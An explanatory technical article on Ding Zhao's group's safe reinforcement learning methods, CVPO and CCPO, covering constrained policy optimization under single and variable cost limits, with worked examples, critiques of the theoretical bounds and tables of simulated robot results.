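# Ding Zhao's group on safe reinforcement learning with changing and multiple constraints

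## The starting point in 2022: learning under one fixed safety limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward behavior that earns more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a measure of harm, which must stay under a set limit while the agent maximizes reward. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) gives the example of a robot arm that must do its job without hitting fragile objects or the people around it.

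In 2022, Zuxin Liu, Ding Zhao and five co-authors published constrained variational policy optimization (CVPO), a method for training an agent under a single safety limit. The group's later work starts from this method. Zhao is an associate professor of mechanical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University and directs the CMU Safe AI Lab, where he supervises Yihang Yao, a PhD candidate. Salesforce's page on Liu says he is a research scientist there and has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon.

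### Reward, cost and the limit

For example, a car might learn to cross a town in a simulator. The *state* is what its sensors register at a given moment: speed, position in the lane, and distance to other cars. An *action* is a setting of the steering wheel and pedals. The *reward* might be the meters of progress since the last moment. The *policy* is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each possible action. The *cost* is a number separate from the reward, for instance 1 for every moment the car spends over the line and 0 otherwise.

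Training also requires *critics*, which are learned functions. The reward critic, $Q_r(s,a)$, predicts how much reward the car will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The cost critic, $Q_c(s,a)$, predicts future cost in the same way.

The usual mathematical frame for all this is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the starting states, the reward, the cost, and a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 that makes later events count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected totals under a policy $\pi$ as

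$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big],$$

and the problem is then

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi)\le\varepsilon .$$

The threshold $\varepsilon$ only matters if some policy that violates it would earn more reward than any policy that satisfies it. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning* calls such policies "tempting", and without them ordinary reward maximization would be enough.

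People tend to state safety limits per episode (one run from start to finish), such as at most 20 violations, while the critics estimate discounted totals. Liu and colleagues convert the per-episode limit into a discounted one by assuming that a violation is equally likely at every step. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an episode of 300 steps, a limit of 20 becomes a discounted limit of about 6.3.

The limit holds on average over episodes, not at every moment or even in every episode. A car that drives nine clean episodes and spends 200 moments over the line in the tenth averages 20 per episode, so it passes. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) raises the same problem with the framework, noting that some starting states can stay unsafe because the constraint averages over them. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a stricter version, in which the cost of every step must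 respect a hard limit. Another stricter requirement is that every policy during training be safe, not just the final one. Both requirements are harder to meet, and CVPO's formulation includes neither.

### The Lagrangian method and its faults

The simplest way to handle a cost is to multiply it by a fixed weight and subtract it from the reward, but the weight is hard to choose. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried this on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle and had to stay inside a safe zone. The robot incurred very high costs with a weight of 1, while a weight of 5 kept the cost down but the robot never learned to earn any reward.

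The Lagrangian method therefore adjusts the weight during training. It replaces the constrained problem with

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-\varepsilon\big),$$

where $\lambda$, the multiplier, acts as what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a "learned price" of violation. Training alternates between two moves. First the policy improves against the current price. Then the price changes in proportion to the overshoot, $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda+\alpha(J_c-\varepsilon))$, with $\alpha$ as the learning rate. This is easy to bolt onto almost any reinforcement learning algorithm, which explains much of its popularity.

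Liu and colleagues object to this method on several counts. For any given policy, the value of $\lambda$ that solves the minimization is infinite if the policy is over the limit and zero if it is under. These values are unusable in practice, so $\lambda$ is raised or lowered in small steps, and the results depend heavily on the learning rate. The policy's learning objective also changes every time $\lambda$ does. No single update is guaranteed to produce a policy that is safe or better than the last one.

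The instability was well known by then. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that the ordinary update behaves like a controller that responds only to accumulated error, which makes it overshoot and oscillate. They added terms for the current error and its rate of change, which made training steadier. Work on the oscillation continued in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), which proposes better controllers.

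Errors in the cost critic make things worse. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that $\lambda$ moves in the wrong direction if the true cost is just under the threshold but the estimate is just over it. The cost critic's estimates have to be accurate because the update compares them with a fixed threshold, whereas a reward critic can be off by a lot and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly.

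Constrained policy optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, computes the multiplier from scratch at each update instead of adjusting it gradually. It approximates the reward and the cost as linear functions of the network's parameters, then solves this simplified problem within a "trust region" of policies close to the old one. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one idealized update can exceed the limit. In their experiments, CPO kept the cost near the limit, while the Lagrangian baseline often over- or under-corrected.

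When CPO's approximation is poor, the real policy can break a limit that the approximate one kept. CPO is also *on-policy*, so each update needs fresh data from the current policy. An *off-policy* method can keep learning from a buffer of old experience, which is an advantage when every new episode may include a crash.

### How CVPO works

Liu and colleagues suppose that the agent has already succeeded and infer which safe actions it probably took, whereas the usual approach is to look for the actions that would maximize reward within the limit. They let the probability that a trajectory counts as a success grow with the exponential of its total reward. Maximizing the probability of success directly is hard, so they maximize a lower bound on it, which involves two unknowns, an auxiliary distribution over actions, $q$, and the policy network, $\pi$. The algorithm improves one while holding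 the other fixed, then swaps. This is the expectation-maximization method from statistics, so the two steps are called the E-step and the M-step.

**The E-step** looks for the best action distribution that obeys the limit. The algorithm freezes the network, draws a batch of states from the buffer (300 in the experiments), samples a number of candidate actions in each, and has both critics score every candidate. It then solves

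$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_q[Q_r] \quad \text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_q[Q_c]\le\varepsilon,\quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)\big]\le\delta .$$

The second constraint keeps $q$ near the old policy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\delta$ is the largest average difference allowed. What makes this tractable is that $q$ is not a neural network. It is a list of probabilities, one for each candidate action, and for such a list the problem is convex, so there are no false optima to get stuck in. Its solution has a closed form:

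$$q^*\ \propto\ \pi\cdot e^{(Q_r-\lambda Q_c)/\eta}.$$

The new distribution $q^*$ is the old policy $\pi$ with its probabilities reweighted. Actions with high predicted reward $Q_r$ gain weight, and actions with high predicted cost $Q_c$ lose it. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much a unit of cost counts against a unit of reward. A large temperature $\eta$ keeps $q^*$ close to the old policy, while a small one concentrates probability on the best-scoring actions.

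As an invented example, suppose the car is behind a slow truck and the old policy is equally likely to overtake (predicted reward 10, predicted cost 4) or stay behind it (reward 8, cost 1). With $\eta$ fixed at 2 and $\lambda$ at 0, the formula gives overtaking a probability of 73%, for an expected cost of about 3.2. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 lowers that probability to 38% and the expected cost to about 2.1.

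The right $\lambda$ and $\eta$ come from a second optimization, the dual problem:

$$\min_{\lambda,\eta\ge 0}\ \lambda\varepsilon+\eta\delta+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r-\lambda Q_c}{\eta}\right)\right].$$

This function is convex and has only two unknowns, so standard software can minimize it. Its slope in $\lambda$ is the threshold $\varepsilon$ minus the expected cost under the reweighted distribution. At the minimum, either the expected cost equals $\varepsilon$, or $\lambda$ is zero because the limit wasn't binding. CVPO still has a multiplier, but it computes the best value afresh for each batch, so there is no learning rate for $\lambda$ that could be set badly.

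Liu and colleagues prove that the solution is unique under mild conditions, such as that predicted reward isn't proportional to predicted cost. They also need at least one distribution within reach of the old policy to satisfy the limit. The computation assumes that the critics are accurate. If $Q_c$ is too low, the E-step will return a precise but unsafe solution, and Liu and colleagues list better cost estimates as future work.

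**The M-step** turns the list of probabilities back into a policy. It trains the network to make the actions that $q^*$ favors more likely:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{q^*}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]\le\delta' ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. This is supervised learning, the same kind of fitting that trains an image classifier on labeled pictures, and it is much better behaved than chasing a reward with a moving penalty. The constraint stops the network from overfitting to one batch.

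If $\delta'$ is smaller than $\delta$, the two limits on movement also guarantee a way to recover from a bad update. Suppose the old policy is safe and the M-step goes badly wrong. The network has still moved by no more than $\delta'$, so the old policy lies within the next E-step's search region, and that step has at least one safe distribution to find. The bad update itself may still be unsafe. The only guarantee on its safety is a worst-case bound similar to CPO's, which divides by $(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.99$ that means multiplying by 10,000, so the bound is probably too loose to reassure anyone who runs a real robot.

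### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested CVPO on five simulated tasks with 10 random seeds each. In Car-Circle, a car earns reward for driving fast around a circle and incurs a cost of 1 when it leaves a safe strip that cuts across the circle. In Point-Goal and Car-Goal, a simple point robot or a car has to reach a series of buttons without hitting fixed obstacles or pressing the wrong button. Point-Button and Car-Button add moving obstacles.

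The off-policy baselines were three standard algorithms with the improved multiplier update from Stooke and colleagues. The on-policy baselines were CPO and two Lagrangian methods, plus an unconstrained algorithm to show how much reward an agent could get if it ignored safety.

The headline claim is that CVPO has "up to 1000 times better sample efficiency" than the on-policy baselines. This doesn't mean it needs a thousandth of the driving time, because Liu and colleagues count violations as part of sample efficiency. They plot reward against the total cost an agent accumulates during training. On that measure, CVPO reached the same reward with 100 to 1,000 times less cost, and they report the large margin on all five tasks.

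Much of the gap probably comes simply from CVPO being off-policy, since a method that reuses old data has fewer chances to crash. The comparison with other off-policy methods is a better test of the two-step idea, because they used the same network sizes and the same rule for training the cost critic. CVPO kept to the limit better than those methods while maintaining high reward, though the paper reports this result only as training curves, without a comparable multiple.

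CVPO's reward came close to that of the unconstrained algorithm. CPO broke the safety limit on the Goal and Button tasks, which Liu and colleagues attributed to its approximations. When they removed the limit on how far the M-step could change the policy, CVPO also broke the safety limit on Car-Button and earned less reward on Car-Circle and Point-Goal.

They also looked at the last 20% of training and found that the third quartile of CVPO's cost was below the limit. They conclude from this that the method satisfies the constraint state by state, which seems too strong. The result shows that at least three quarters of the measured costs were under the limit. That is better than an average under the limit, but it doesn't show whether the constraint was met at each moment of driving.

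The tasks were also fairly easy. To save computing time, Liu and colleagues shortened the episodes and kept the layout of buttons and obstacles in the Goal task constant, whereas the original benchmark shuffles it every episode. CVPO is also slow to compute because every E-step scores many candidate actions and solves an optimization problem. In 2024, Wu and colleagues compared their own method with CVPO and other methods, and reported that theirs reached the same reward with fewer samples and fewer violations.

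A further limitation, which shaped the group's next paper, is that an engineer has to choose $\varepsilon$ before training begins. This value enters the dual problem at every E-step, where it determines $\lambda$ and therefore the probabilities that the network learns to imitate. The trained network takes only the state as input, so the limit can't be changed afterward. If a car's policy was trained to allow 20 moments over the line, lowering the limit to 10 on a rainy day requires training a second policy from scratch, with more violations during training. Constraint-conditioned policy optimization (CCPO) was designed to remove this need for retraining in 2023, a few months before gradient shaping (GradS) addressed the case of several limits at once.

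## One policy for many safety limits: how the 2023 method works

CVPO produces a policy for a single limit, but a machine that works in varied surroundings needs several limits. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (CCPO), give the example of an autonomous car, which can drive under a looser limit on an empty highway than in a crowded city. Stricter limits usually mean less reward, so a limit strict enough for the city would slow the car down on the highway. CCPO trains one network that takes both the limit and the state as inputs. An operator could then set the limit to 40 for a highway trip and 10 for a city trip without retraining the network.

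### The problem

Yao and colleagues call this problem *versatile safe reinforcement learning*. The policy becomes $\pi(a|s,\varepsilon)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the limit is $\varepsilon$. It should be the best safe policy for every limit in a range:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_r\big(\pi(\cdot|\varepsilon)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c\big(\pi(\cdot|\varepsilon)\big)\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every }\varepsilon\in[\varepsilon_L,\varepsilon_H].$$

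Training a separate policy for each limit from 10 to 70 in steps of five would take thirteen training runs, each with its own crashes. Yao and colleagues therefore add two requirements. The first is that the agent may collect data under only a few limits, called training thresholds, such as 20, 40 and 60. The second, called zero-shot adaptation, is that the agent must also be safe under limits it never used while collecting data, such as 30.

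The limit can vary, but what the cost measures stays fixed. If the cost counts the moments when the car is over the line, a user can change how many the trained policy allows, but can't make it limit the car's speed instead. The policy also doesn't choose the limit for each street, so a person or another system has to supply $\varepsilon$.

Yao and colleagues believe CCPO was the first successful *online* method of this kind, meaning that the agent gathers its own data by acting. Researchers were developing offline methods, which learn from recorded data, at the same time. Liu, Yao, Zhao and others had released one, the Constrained Decision Transformer, earlier in 2023. Guo et al. (2025) later presented another that adapts to varying thresholds in *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

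### A critic that depends on the limit

The limit enters CVPO's E-step as a plain number, so one could change it from 20 to 30 and solve again, but the critics would then be wrong. Their predictions depend on the policy the car follows afterwards, and that policy is different under a limit of 30 than under a limit of 20. Overtaking a truck leads to little future cost if the car drives cautiously for the rest of the trip, and to more if it goes on to overtake everything else. Both critics therefore have to take the limit into account, and they have to be accurate even for limits under which the agent has no data.

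The obvious fix is to append $\varepsilon$ to the critic's inputs and leave the rest to training. With data from three limits, though, a neural network that fits perfectly at 20, 40 and 60 could output almost anything at 30. Yao and colleagues impose more structure. The first of CCPO's two modules, *versatile value estimation*, splits each critic into two parts:

$$Q(s,a|\varepsilon)=\psi(s,a)^\top z(\varepsilon).$$

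Here $\psi(s,a)$ is a list of $M$ numbers, called features, that depend only on the situation and the action, and $z(\varepsilon)$ is a list of $M$ numbers that depend only on the limit. Each critic multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results to get its prediction. The reward critic and the cost critic each have their own $\psi$ and $z$, and training fits both parts jointly.

An invented example shows how this produces an estimate for a new limit. Suppose that $M=2$ and that training has produced $z(\varepsilon)=(1,\ \varepsilon/60)$ for the cost critic. For the car behind the truck, let the features of overtaking be $(1,9)$ and those of staying behind be $(0.5,1.5)$. Under a limit of 20, the predicted costs are 4 for overtaking and 1 for staying behind. Under a limit of 30, $z$ is $(1,0.5)$, so the predicted costs are 5.5 and 1.25. The car never drove under a limit of 30,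 but only $z$ has to be recalculated because the features of the situation haven't changed.

The same $z(\varepsilon)$ applies to every state and action, so the agent doesn't have to learn separately how the limit affects each one. All the data help fit the same $M$ curves. If those curves are smooth, a few points on each may be enough to estimate the rest.

Yao and colleagues took the idea from *successor features*, a technique for transferring what an agent has learned to a new task. Peter Dayan proposed an early form in 1993, and André Barreto and colleagues generalized it in 2017. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r=\phi^\top w$. For a delivery robot, the features might be the parcels it delivers and the energy it uses, with $w$ giving the value of each. The agent learns how much of each feature it will accumulate in the future if it follows a given policy. These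 discounted totals are the successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, and the value of an action is then

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w.$$

If the price of energy doubles, the robot can re-evaluate its policy immediately by changing $w$, without relearning how its actions affect the world.

CCPO uses the same form of equation, but the reason it holds for successor features doesn't apply here. With successor features, the split is exact because adding up a weighted sum of rewards over time gives the same weighted sum of their totals. A safety limit isn't a weight on anything the agent collects. Changing it changes which policy is best, but not the rewards, the costs or the physics. In CCPO, $z(\varepsilon)$ therefore has to represent the effect of the policy, which in successor features is part of $\psi^\pi$. Algebra doesn't guarantee that this effect can be separated from the situation in this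 way. Yao and colleagues assume that it can, and argue that this is reasonable because with enough features one can usually find such a split.

They are right that the assumption holds with enough features, but this makes it weaker support than it looks. With training thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, three features can reproduce *any* critic exactly at those thresholds if each feature is the critic's prediction at one threshold and $z$ selects the matching feature. A perfect fit at the training thresholds therefore doesn't show whether the split is correct at 30. The estimate there depends on how smoothly $z$ varies between the thresholds it was fitted to.

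### Many solutions, one network

The second module trains the policy using the critics, which work for any limit. Yao and colleagues call this module *conditioned variational inference*, and it applies CVPO's two-step procedure to many limits at once.

The algorithm samples a set of limits $\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2,\dots$ from the range. For each one it solves CVPO's E-step, with the limit-dependent critics in place of the ordinary ones. The solution has the same closed form as before:

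$$q_i^*(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi(a|s,\varepsilon_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a|\varepsilon_i)-\lambda_i\,Q_c(s,a|\varepsilon_i)}{\eta_i}\right).$$

Each limit has its own multiplier $\lambda_i$ and temperature $\eta_i$. Both come from solving the dual problem that Liu and colleagues derived for CVPO, with $\varepsilon_i$ and the limit-dependent critics substituted in. In the CCPO paper's version of the formula, $\delta$ multiplies the last term instead of being a separate term, probably because a plus sign is missing.

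The M-step then fits a single network to all the solutions. It maximizes the average, over the sampled limits, of how probable the network makes the actions that each $q_i^*$ favors:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{q_i^*}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a|s,\varepsilon_i)\big]\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s,\varepsilon_i)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s,\varepsilon_i)\big)\big]\le\delta'\ \text{ for every } i,$$

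where $n$ is the number of sampled limits. This is ordinary supervised learning, as in CVPO, except that each example now comes with a limit attached. The network sees the same state many times, paired with a strict limit and cautious actions or with a loose limit and bold ones, and has to learn the difference. All limits count equally in the average. The restriction on movement applies to each of them separately, so the network can't improve its behavior under loose limits by changing abruptly under strict ones.

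CCPO can adapt zero-shot because the limits it samples don't have to be training thresholds. The E-step for a limit of 33 needs states, candidate actions and critics, which are all available without running any episodes under that limit. CCPO collects data, the dangerous and expensive part of reinforcement learning, only at the training thresholds and uses computation instead for the limits in between.

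The Lagrangian method is harder to extend in this way, because each limit would need a multiplier of its own, adjusted over many updates.

CVPO requires that some distribution near the old policy satisfy the limit, which is known as Slater's condition. In CCPO this has to hold for every limit sampled, and the strictest limits are the most likely to fail it. Strict limits may also lead to states that are rare in the training data, because those states come from episodes run under the training thresholds. A car under a limit of 10 may keep to parts of the road that cars under limits of 20 to 60 seldom use, and the critics will have had little training on those parts.

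### An example with three actions

Suppose the car is approaching a bend and can take it fast, at medium speed or slowly. The current policy gives each action a probability of one third. The reward critic predicts 10, 6 and 2, and the cost critic predicts 50, 30 and 10. If the temperature $\eta$ is 2, the formula for $q^*$ gives the following results.

| Multiplier λ | Fast | Medium | Slow | Expected cost | Expected reward |
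|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 41.5 | 8.3 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 30 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 18.5 | 3.7 |

In the top row, subtracting 0.1 times the cost from each reward gives 5, 3 and 1. Dividing by 2 gives 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, whose exponentials are about 12.2, 4.5 and 1.6. Each action's new probability is its exponential divided by the sum of all three.

In practice, the operator supplies a limit, and solving the dual problem gives the multiplier. A limit of 41.5 gives $\lambda=0.1$ and a bold driver, while a limit of 18.5 gives $\lambda=0.3$ and a cautious one. Both drivers come from the same predictions about the same bend. The M-step would then train the network to output the top row for a limit of 41.5 and the bottom row for a limit of 18.5.

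The example holds the critics and the temperature $\eta$ fixed, but in CCPO the critics change with the limit. Under a strict limit, the car would drive more carefully after the bend, so the predicted costs would probably be lower for all three actions. CCPO also solves for $\eta$. The example has to keep it fixed because each reward is exactly a fifth of the corresponding cost, and CVPO's proof of a unique solution excludes this proportional case.

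The trust region would also slow the change in policy. Both the bold and the cautious distribution have a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.27 from the starting policy. If $\delta$ were 0.1, neither would be allowed, and a single E-step could lower the expected cost only from 30 to about 23. No distribution inside the trust region would satisfy a limit of 18.5, so Slater's condition would fail until the policy had become more cautious over several rounds. No policy could ever meet a limit of 5, since even the slowest action has a cost of 10.

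### What the bound on violations rests on

Yao and colleagues prove that the error of the critics at unseen limits is bounded, and that the same bound applies to violations. If the average cost under a limit $\varepsilon$ is $J_c$, then with confidence $1-\alpha$

$$J_c-\varepsilon\ \le\ \frac{z_{\alpha/2}\,B(p)}{N^{\beta(p)}}\ \sigma K_c\sqrt{M}.$$

$N$ is the number of training thresholds, $M$ is the number of features, and $K_c$ is the maximum size of a cost-critic feature. The proof approximates each entry of $z(\varepsilon)$ by a polynomial of degree $p$, and $\sigma$ measures how far the true curve deviates from that polynomial. The factor $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the usual multiplier from the normal distribution, 1.96 for 95% confidence, and is unrelated to $z(\varepsilon)$. $B$ and $\beta$ are functions of $p$ that Yao and colleagues define in an appendix.

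The two bounds are linked because the E-step keeps the *predicted* cost under the limit, which means the true cost can exceed the limit only by as much as the prediction is too low.

More training thresholds make the bound smaller, at a rate set by $\beta(p)$. If $\beta$ were 1, going from three thresholds to six would halve the bound, and if $\beta$ were one half, the same change would cut it by about 29%. A wider range of limits tends to require larger $K_c$ and $M$, which make the bound larger.

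How reassuring this is depends on the assumptions. One is that the critic splits exactly into $\psi$ and $z$, which is doubtful for the reasons above. Another is that each entry of $z$ is a polynomial in the limit plus a normally distributed random remainder. For a given task, though, $z(\varepsilon)$ is a fixed curve rather than a random one, and its departures from a polynomial will often be systematic. Once the limit is too loose to bind, the best policy stops changing, so the true critic is flat. In the three-action example this happens at a cost of about 47, where $\lambda$ reaches zero. No polynomial can vary on one side of such a point and be flat on the other. There may also be sudden changes, for instance if a shortcut is worth taking under a limit of 16 but impossible under a limit of 14. Errors would then be concentrated around 15 instead of scattered evenly like noise.

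The training thresholds must also divide the range evenly. Thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 can count as an even division of the range from 10 to 70, since they are the midpoints of three equal parts. But the agent never trains with a limit as low as 10, so the critic has to extrapolate to it. That is unfortunate, because an operator would choose the strictest limits when safety matters most.

Yao and colleagues add that $\beta$ increases with $p$, and conclude that a more capable model of $z$ needs fewer training thresholds. This seems too optimistic when there are only three, because three points can't determine a polynomial of degree higher than two. Carl Runge showed in 1901 that high-degree polynomials through evenly spaced points can swing widely near the ends of the interval. $B(p)$ also changes with $p$, so a larger exponent doesn't by itself mean a smaller bound. If the remainder were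 zero, the theorem as stated would give a bound of zero even with a single training threshold, although one point can't determine a curve. The theorem must implicitly assume that there are more thresholds than the degree of the polynomial.

The formula omits several ordinary sources of error. It includes the number of thresholds but not the number of episodes, so it assumes that the critics are well trained at 20, 40 and 60. It also has no term for error in the M-step, where the network only approximates the solutions it imitates. Finally, the theorem applies to the critics of the best policy for each limit, but during training the critics evaluate the agent's current policy.

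Even if every assumption held, the bound would apply only to the average cost. If the bound were 3 and the limit 20, one could be 95% confident that the average cost is at most 23, which is over the limit. A single trip could still have a cost of 0 or 100. The 95% refers to the random remainder in $z(\varepsilon)$, not to the share of trips that are safe. Yao and colleagues also don't give values for $\sigma$, $K_c$ and $M$ in the main text, so an engineer can't use the formula to work out how much margin a real car would need. The formula is better read as an argument that more training thresholds should help, and the method's safety is better judged by experiment.

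### The cost in computation

Yao and colleagues name one limitation, computing time. CCPO takes longer to train than Lagrangian methods because it has to solve optimization problems in the E-step. CVPO already had this drawback with one problem per batch of states, and CCPO solves one for every limit it samples. The extra computation is only needed during training. After that, choosing an action takes one pass through the network, with the limit as an extra input.

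Covering several kinds of harm would require more data. In the first version of the paper, from October 2023, Yao and colleagues wrote that the method could be applied directly to multiple constraints. They dropped this remark from the conference version, where they wrote only that they use a single constraint for ease of demonstration. The two-step procedure could in principle handle several constraints, with a critic and a multiplier for each. But three training thresholds for each of four constraints would make 81 combinations under which to collect data.

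## How well one policy adapts: simulated robots and a walking machine

Yao and colleagues tested whether CCPO stays within a limit of 30 after collecting data only at 20, 40 and 60, which the theory does not settle. They used five simulated tasks: Ball-Circle, Car-Circle, Drone-Circle, Drone-Run and Ant-Run, where the "ant" is a four-legged walker. The Circle tasks follow the pattern of Car-Circle in the CVPO experiments. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for speed and incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary on either side or exceeds a speed limit set for that robot.

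Yao and colleagues evaluated the agents at thirteen limits, from 10 to 70 in steps of 5, ten of which were new. Four of the new limits (10, 15, 65 and 70) lie outside the range from 20 to 60, so the agents had to extrapolate to them. Each result is an average over five random seeds, with 50 episodes per seed.

The main measure is the *constraint violation*, $\max(0,\ \text{cost}-\varepsilon)$. With a limit of $\varepsilon = 30$, an episode with a cost of 33 counts as 3, and one with a cost of 20 counts as 0. This is stricter than the average-cost limit that CCPO is trained to meet, because low-cost episodes can't offset high-cost ones. The main results average the violation over all thirteen limits, which can hide a problem at one of them. For example, an average violation of 0.59 could mean 7.7 at a limit of 10 and none at the others. Yao and colleagues also plot the results for each limit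 and describe CCPO's curves as smooth.

### Two simpler ways to get an adjustable policy

Yao and colleagues compared CCPO with two simpler approaches. One appends the limit to the state and otherwise uses an ordinary Lagrangian method. They implemented this approach with SAC and DDPG, two standard off-policy algorithms.

The other approach trains a separate policy for each of the three limits and blends the two nearest. For a limit $\varepsilon$ and neighbors $\varepsilon_1<\varepsilon_2$, the weights are

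$$w_1=\frac{\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1},\qquad w_2=\frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1}.$$

At a limit of 30, the policies for 20 and 40 get equal weight. At a limit of 10, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, so the blend extrapolates past the stricter policy. If the policy for 20 would drive at 10 meters per second and the policy for 40 at 14, this blend drives at 8. Yao and colleagues took this idea from control theory and applied it to PPO and TRPO, two standard on-policy algorithms.

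The table gives the average violation over all thirteen limits, followed by the average reward.

| Task | CCPO | SAC with limit as input | DDPG with limit as input | Blended PPO | Blended TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 / 711 | 5.32 / 774 | 2.81 / 763 | 3.11 / 638 | 4.50 / 699 |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 / 406 | 12.18 / 332 | 14.48 / 449 | 9.09 / 440 | 7.84 / 461 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 / 631 | 13.24 / 694 | 19.62 / 735 | 0.45 / 393 | 6.55 / 381 |
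| Drone-Run | 0.23 / 459 | 8.66 / 356 | 11.33 / 245 | 9.46 / 399 | 47.97 / 462 |
| Ant-Run | 3.13 / 661 | 8.47 / 616 | 23.69 / 595 | 5.16 / 636 | 0.22 / 630 |

CCPO had the lowest violation on four of the five tasks, usually by a wide margin. The most striking case is Drone-Run, where blended TRPO earned almost the same reward as CCPO but exceeded the limit by 48 on average, when the limits themselves average 40. On the ten new limits, its average violation was 60. It must therefore have done much better at the other limits of 20, 40 and 60, which suggests that the blending caused the violations rather than the policies that went into it. A drone's path depends on its commands in a complicated way, so the average of two safe commands may not be safe.

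The published averages are slightly inconsistent. CCPO's average violation on Ball-Circle is 0.83 over the ten new limits, so it should be at least 0.64 over all thirteen, but the reported figure is 0.59. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison with the baselines on that task.

### Where CCPO lost

On Ant-Run, blended TRPO had a violation of 0.22, compared with 3.13 for CCPO. On the new limits, blended TRPO's violation was 0.03. CCPO earned about 5% more reward, but Yao and colleagues rank methods by safety first and compare rewards only between methods that both satisfy the constraint, so blended TRPO ranks higher.

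Blended TRPO was safer on the ant, a complex robot, than on the ball or the car. This also contradicts their explanation of the other results, which is that blending works for robots with simple dynamics, like the ball and the car, but fails for complex ones.

Blended PPO and CCPO are closer on Drone-Circle than they look in the table. On the new limits alone, blended PPO had a violation of 0.21 and CCPO 0.47. That difference is within the variation between runs, and blended PPO earned little more than half as much reward, so most people would still choose CCPO. Blended PPO would rank higher if safety strictly came before reward.

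CCPO often traded reward for safety. It earned the most reward only on Ant-Run, the one task where it wasn't the safest method. On Car-Circle, three of the four baselines earned more, but all three violated the limits far more often or more severely.

Yao and colleagues also claim that CCPO uses training thresholds at least twice as efficiently as training separate policies. As evidence, they gave blended TRPO six training thresholds (20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70) and CCPO three. Blended TRPO's average violation fell from 16.7 to 12.5, while CCPO's was 0.69. The comparison covers only four tasks and leaves out Ant-Run, the one task on which the claim is false, because blended TRPO was already safer there with three thresholds. Adding Ant-Run to the three-threshold comparison would give averages of 1.2 for CCPO and 13.4 for blended TRPO, so CCPO would still be safer overall.

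The choice of baseline matters more. Yao and colleagues call blended TRPO the strongest baseline, but on the same four tasks, blended PPO with three thresholds had an average violation of 5.5, less than half of blended TRPO's average with six. CCPO still beats both easily. But it is hard to infer a factor of two from this experiment, since nobody increased the number of thresholds until a baseline matched CCPO. Counting thresholds also ignores how many episodes each method ran at each one, which determines how much data an engineer would have to collect.

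### Which part of CCPO did the work

Yao and colleagues also removed CCPO's two modules one at a time. These are the factored critic, which is split into two parts, and the variational procedure for training the policy. The entries are again violation and reward.

| Task | Full CCPO | Without the factored critic | Without the variational procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 / 711 | 0.60 / 675 | 1.44 / 641 |
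| Car-Circle | 1.60 / 406 | 6.42 / 370 | 1.66 / 387 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 / 631 | 8.67 / 426 | 2.36 / 521 |
| Drone-Run | 0.23 / 459 | 3.28 / 418 | 0.81 / 387 |
| Ant-Run | 3.13 / 661 | 10.66 / 429 | 3.51 / 466 |

The factored critic mattered more for safety than the variational procedure on every task except Ball-Circle. There, removing it barely changed the overall violation, and the violation on new limits fell from 0.83 to 0.73. The ball may be simple enough for an ordinary critic to handle. Removing the variational procedure lowered the reward on every task, by 5% on Car-Circle and 30% on Ant-Run.

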